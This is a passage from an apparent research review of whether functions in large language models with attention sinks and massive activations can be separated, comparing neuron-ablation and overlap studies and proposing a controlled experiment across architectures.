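If researchers can remove one ability from a model with sinks and massive activations without harming its other abilities, the outliers do not rule out separability, the second of the three senses of "modular". Several groups have run such tests on models with strong outliers, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, though most were not studying outliers.

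The studies measure whether some neurons are more active for one function than for others, how many neurons two functions share, and how much each function degrades when researchers disable the neurons behind one of them. Only the last measurement tests separability directly, because a neuron can respond to a subject without contributing to the answer, and two functions can use different neurons and still depend on each other.

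### Early evidence

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied two older models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Because T5, unlike Switch Transformer, is not a mixture of experts, they sorted its neurons into groups after training, without changing what the model computes. They scored how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 small classification problems. The neurons that were best at one kind of problem tended to lie in the same few groups, and disturbing 3% of the groups brought performance on the corresponding function close to random guessing. Each group's function was largely settled after about 15% of training, while the functions of individual neurons took until about 75%.

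In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) removed just enough feed-forward neurons from Mistral 7B to cut next-token accuracy on one kind of text by about 20%. They chose the neurons by comparing each neuron's average activity on that text with its average on a general collection of text. Removing the physics neurons left accuracy on biology at 98% of its original level and on computer code at 99%. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy much more on European Parliament records (to 44%) than on the philosophy papers themselves (to 78%). Some of the same patterns of overlap appeared in randomly initialized models, so overlap alone is weak evidence that training has produced modules.

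### A component that every task uses

The result of a modularity test can depend on how researchers treat the components that all tasks share. Suppose task A uses components 1, 2, 3 and S, and task B uses 4, 5, 6 and S. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components both tasks use divided by the number that at least one uses. Here the overlap is 1/7, or 14%. If researchers exclude S, it is zero.

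Suppose S contributes 97 units to each task and the other components contribute 1 unit each. One can weight the index by dividing the sum of each component's smaller contribution by the sum of each component's larger contribution, which gives 97/(97 + 6), or 94%.

| Treatment of S in the invented example | Overlap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Count it as one component of seven | 14% |
| Weight every component by its contribution | 94% |
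| Leave it out | 0% |
| Subtract whatever is the same in both tasks | 0% |

All four rows describe the same network with the same damage. Removing components 1 to 3 harms only task A, and removing S harms both tasks. A and B are therefore separable from each other, but neither is separable from S.

The early feed-forward block that writes a massive activation is much like S. As in the LLaMA2 tests, it can look essential to every task or to none, depending on what value replaces the activation.

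### Four domains of reasoning

The largest of the 2026 studies measures both overlap and damage. Han and colleagues gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Each problem comes in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Every feed-forward neuron $i$ receives the score

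$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its activity on the two versions and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the versions and the answer is sensitive to it.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means two tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23% of their neurons, and tasks in different domains shared about 6%. Random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

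This method automatically leaves out S. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem scores zero, however much the model's output depends on it. The method also scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, whereas a massive activation usually arises at the first, so the neurons that write it are very unlikely to enter any task's set.

The removal test also cannot show the effect of a constant neuron, because Han and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's activity with its activity on the other version of the problem, which is the same for a constant neuron. However, they repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with the selected neurons set to zero, which would disable a shared constant neuron if the sets contained one. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

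| Domain whose neurons they changed | Other version: same domain | Other version: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Zeroing the neurons did less damage overall than substituting activity from the other version, because the substituted activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Zeroing still harmed the same domain more than the others in every row, and the others lost at most 0.7 points. Few of the selected neurons are therefore needed for every task. Language is the clearest module and social reasoning the weakest. Across all six models, disrupting the social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 elsewhere, a difference that was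 not statistically significant.

The separation also weakens as the sets grow. For the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, compared with about 2.6% expected by chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 in the others. Replacing the top 0.1% lowered them by 18.3 and 2.0 points. The most important neurons for a task are specialized, but many more neurons ranked below them are shared by several domains.

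Han and colleagues also ran the method on GPT-2 Small and found only a division between language and everything else. The other modules are more likely missing because GPT-2 Small fails nearly all the reasoning tasks than because its outliers differ, since it too has strong sinks and massive activations.

### Languages separate more cleanly than school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, are the only ones among these groups to mention massive activations, and they deliberately leave out the neurons they associate with them. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. For each feed-forward neuron $n$, they measured its average activity $M_{d,n}$ in each of four domains and computed the share that belongs to domain $d$:

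$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. All comparisons exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, about 230 to 460 per model, because removing these neurons from the model harms its performance in every domain.

They first compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the largest shares, then subtracted the increase in loss caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The loss on that domain rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats per token in the three models, while the average change in the other domains was at most 0.06 nats in either direction. In Mistral-7B, which has a well-documented massive activation, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and on English by only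 0.013, a nearly complete separation.

Armstrong and colleagues then compared four groups of school subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A simple classifier could identify a question's group from the model's internal activity with over 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% in any group, whereas 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons did for languages and code. They conclude that a model can represent a subject without having a part for it that could be removed separately. They attribute the contrast to the training data, in which Chinese and English use different tokens but biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

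The paper describes the damage across subjects as flat, which seems too strong. The average accuracy loss was 0.121 to 0.181 in the same subject group and 0.031 to 0.076 in the others. With only about a thousand questions, these figures must be fractions, meaning losses of 12 to 18 percentage points and 3 to 8 percentage points. The ratio reached 2.4 in one model, so there is some separation, though it is weak.

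Part of the apparent conflict with Han and colleagues may therefore come from the number of neurons removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio of damage inside a domain to damage outside it fell from 9.0 with the top 0.1% of neurons removed to 4.7 with 1% and 2.6 with 5%. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%. Their models were also much smaller, and they ranked neurons by activity alone, which can miss neurons that matter to the answer. They acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find other neurons.

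In this study, overlap between neuron sets was nearly useless as evidence of whether functions are separate. The sets for most pairs of subjects overlapped by less than 0.2%, even though the subjects were hard to separate. The sets for languages overlapped by at most 0.29%. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 1%, so most of these figures are below chance. The selection method explains this. A neuron's shares across domains add up to one, so a large share in one domain leaves less for the rest, which pushes the sets apart whether or not the functions are separate.

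The language modules also affect mathematics, a supposedly unrelated ability. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points and removing the English neurons lowered it by 13.3. Differences of a few points mean little, because there were only 150 questions and removing random neurons from Qwen2.5-1.5B raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%.

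Excluding the most active neurons is reasonable for testing whether Chinese can be separated from English, but it doesn't show what the excluded neurons do. They may supply a constant, like the source of a massive activation, or they may perform a computation that every domain needs and that changes with the text. Armstrong and colleagues chose them by average activity, which cannot distinguish these cases. Setting each excluded neuron to its average activity for the token's position would help distinguish them. If the model kept working, the neurons would be supplying constants that the domains share, and if every domain still failed, the domains would share some computation that depends on the text.

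### Modules found without removing anything

Two other studies look for modules in language models without testing damage, so neither shows how much unrelated ability a model would lose.

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find functions by sorting neurons and texts into matching groups. The algorithm favors groupings in which each group of neurons is especially active on its own texts, and it penalizes very small groups. In three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the groups corresponded to recognizable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. For the largest model with 15 groups, a simple classifier identified a text's category from the groups' average activity with 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for groups from an ordinary clustering method.

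Yu and colleagues' algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one group, so the overlap between groups would be zero in any network. They also normalize each neuron's activity across all the texts, which removes differences in its usual level. A neuron that stays near 100 on every text and one that stays near 0.1 then look alike if they fluctuate in proportion. In the invented example, the algorithm would have to assign S to either A or B, probably based on small fluctuations. Yu and colleagues intend each assignment only as a neuron's primary function, but the lack of overlap cannot show that the functions are independent.

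Saha and colleagues treat shared information more explicitly. They look for a linear map that divides a network's activity into one part for each of two functions and a remainder. They tested these parts by removing them in small recurrent networks, which process input one step at a time. One network had to judge either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
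|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Color | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The first two removals form a double dissociation, although both tasks also depend on the remainder. This real network shows the same pattern as the invented example. When one task contained all or part of another task's computation, the two hardly separated, and random maps with the same flexibility also failed to separate motion from color, so the method does not find modules everywhere.

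Saha and colleagues used a retrieval test to check whether syntax and meaning dissociate in language models, although their abstract describes the dissociation as occurring "under subspace ablation". They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbors in the syntax part had the same grammar, and whether those in the meaning part were paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, the syntax part was no better than the meaning part at finding grammatical matches when the map could only sort individual neurons. Its relative advantage was 85% with a rotation and 95% with a general linear map. This is good evidence that information about syntax and meaning lies in different directions, but a model might still need both parts for either function.

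Massive activations could also affect the retrieval test, because the researchers represent each sentence by the average of its tokens' vectors. A value of 3,000 on the first token adds 300 to the average of a ten-token sentence and 150 to that of a twenty-token one, so the average would depend on the sentence's length. Sentences with the same grammatical template tend to have similar lengths, which would make them easier to match. This effect is unlikely to fully explain the separation, which persisted throughout GPT-2 XL, because massive activations are usually absent from a model's first layers.

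### Comparing matched models with and without sinks

The removal tests show that functions can be separable in models with sinks and massive activations. They cannot show whether these outliers make functions more or less separable, because none of the studies compares matched models with and without sinks. Fu and colleagues have trained such models, but they measured head collapse and did not test whether a function could be removed.

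The designs that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained at 7 billion parameters would make a good experiment because four of them vary sinks and massive activations partly independently, with perplexities between 9.8 and 10.1.

| Design | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Explicit gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Many | Large | No |
| Sandwich normalization | Many | Much smaller | No |
| Separate gate for each head | Few | Much smaller | Yes |
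| No training on short contexts | Few | Even larger | No |

Researchers could train each design several times on the same mixture of English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Languages are a better choice than reasoning tasks because models can predict text in them after modest training, and because Armstrong and colleagues found clear separation with only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers would then select and remove each language's neurons in every model, and measure how much the loss rises for that language and for the others.

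If massive activations make functions depend on one another, removing one language should harm the others less in the second and third designs than in the first. If sinks help keep functions separate by letting heads stay inactive when they aren't needed, the harm to other languages should be greatest in the last design, which has few sinks and no gates to replace them. If the outliers are by-products with little effect on organization, the languages should be about equally separable in all four designs.

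Excluding the most active 0.1% of neurons as common components would remove the source of the massive activation in the standard model, but the gated model has no comparable source, so the exclusion would remove something else there. The researchers would therefore have to report results with and without the exclusion, and with both zero and average values as replacements. They would also need to check for sinks at the text lengths they test, because the low sink ratio in the last design comes from texts of only 64 tokens.

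The experiment should remove attention heads as well as neurons, because sinks act in attention heads. The removal tests that Han et al. and Armstrong et al. ran in language models changed only feed-forward neurons. The closest result for heads is still Guo et al.'s test of a single head in Llama 2 7B.
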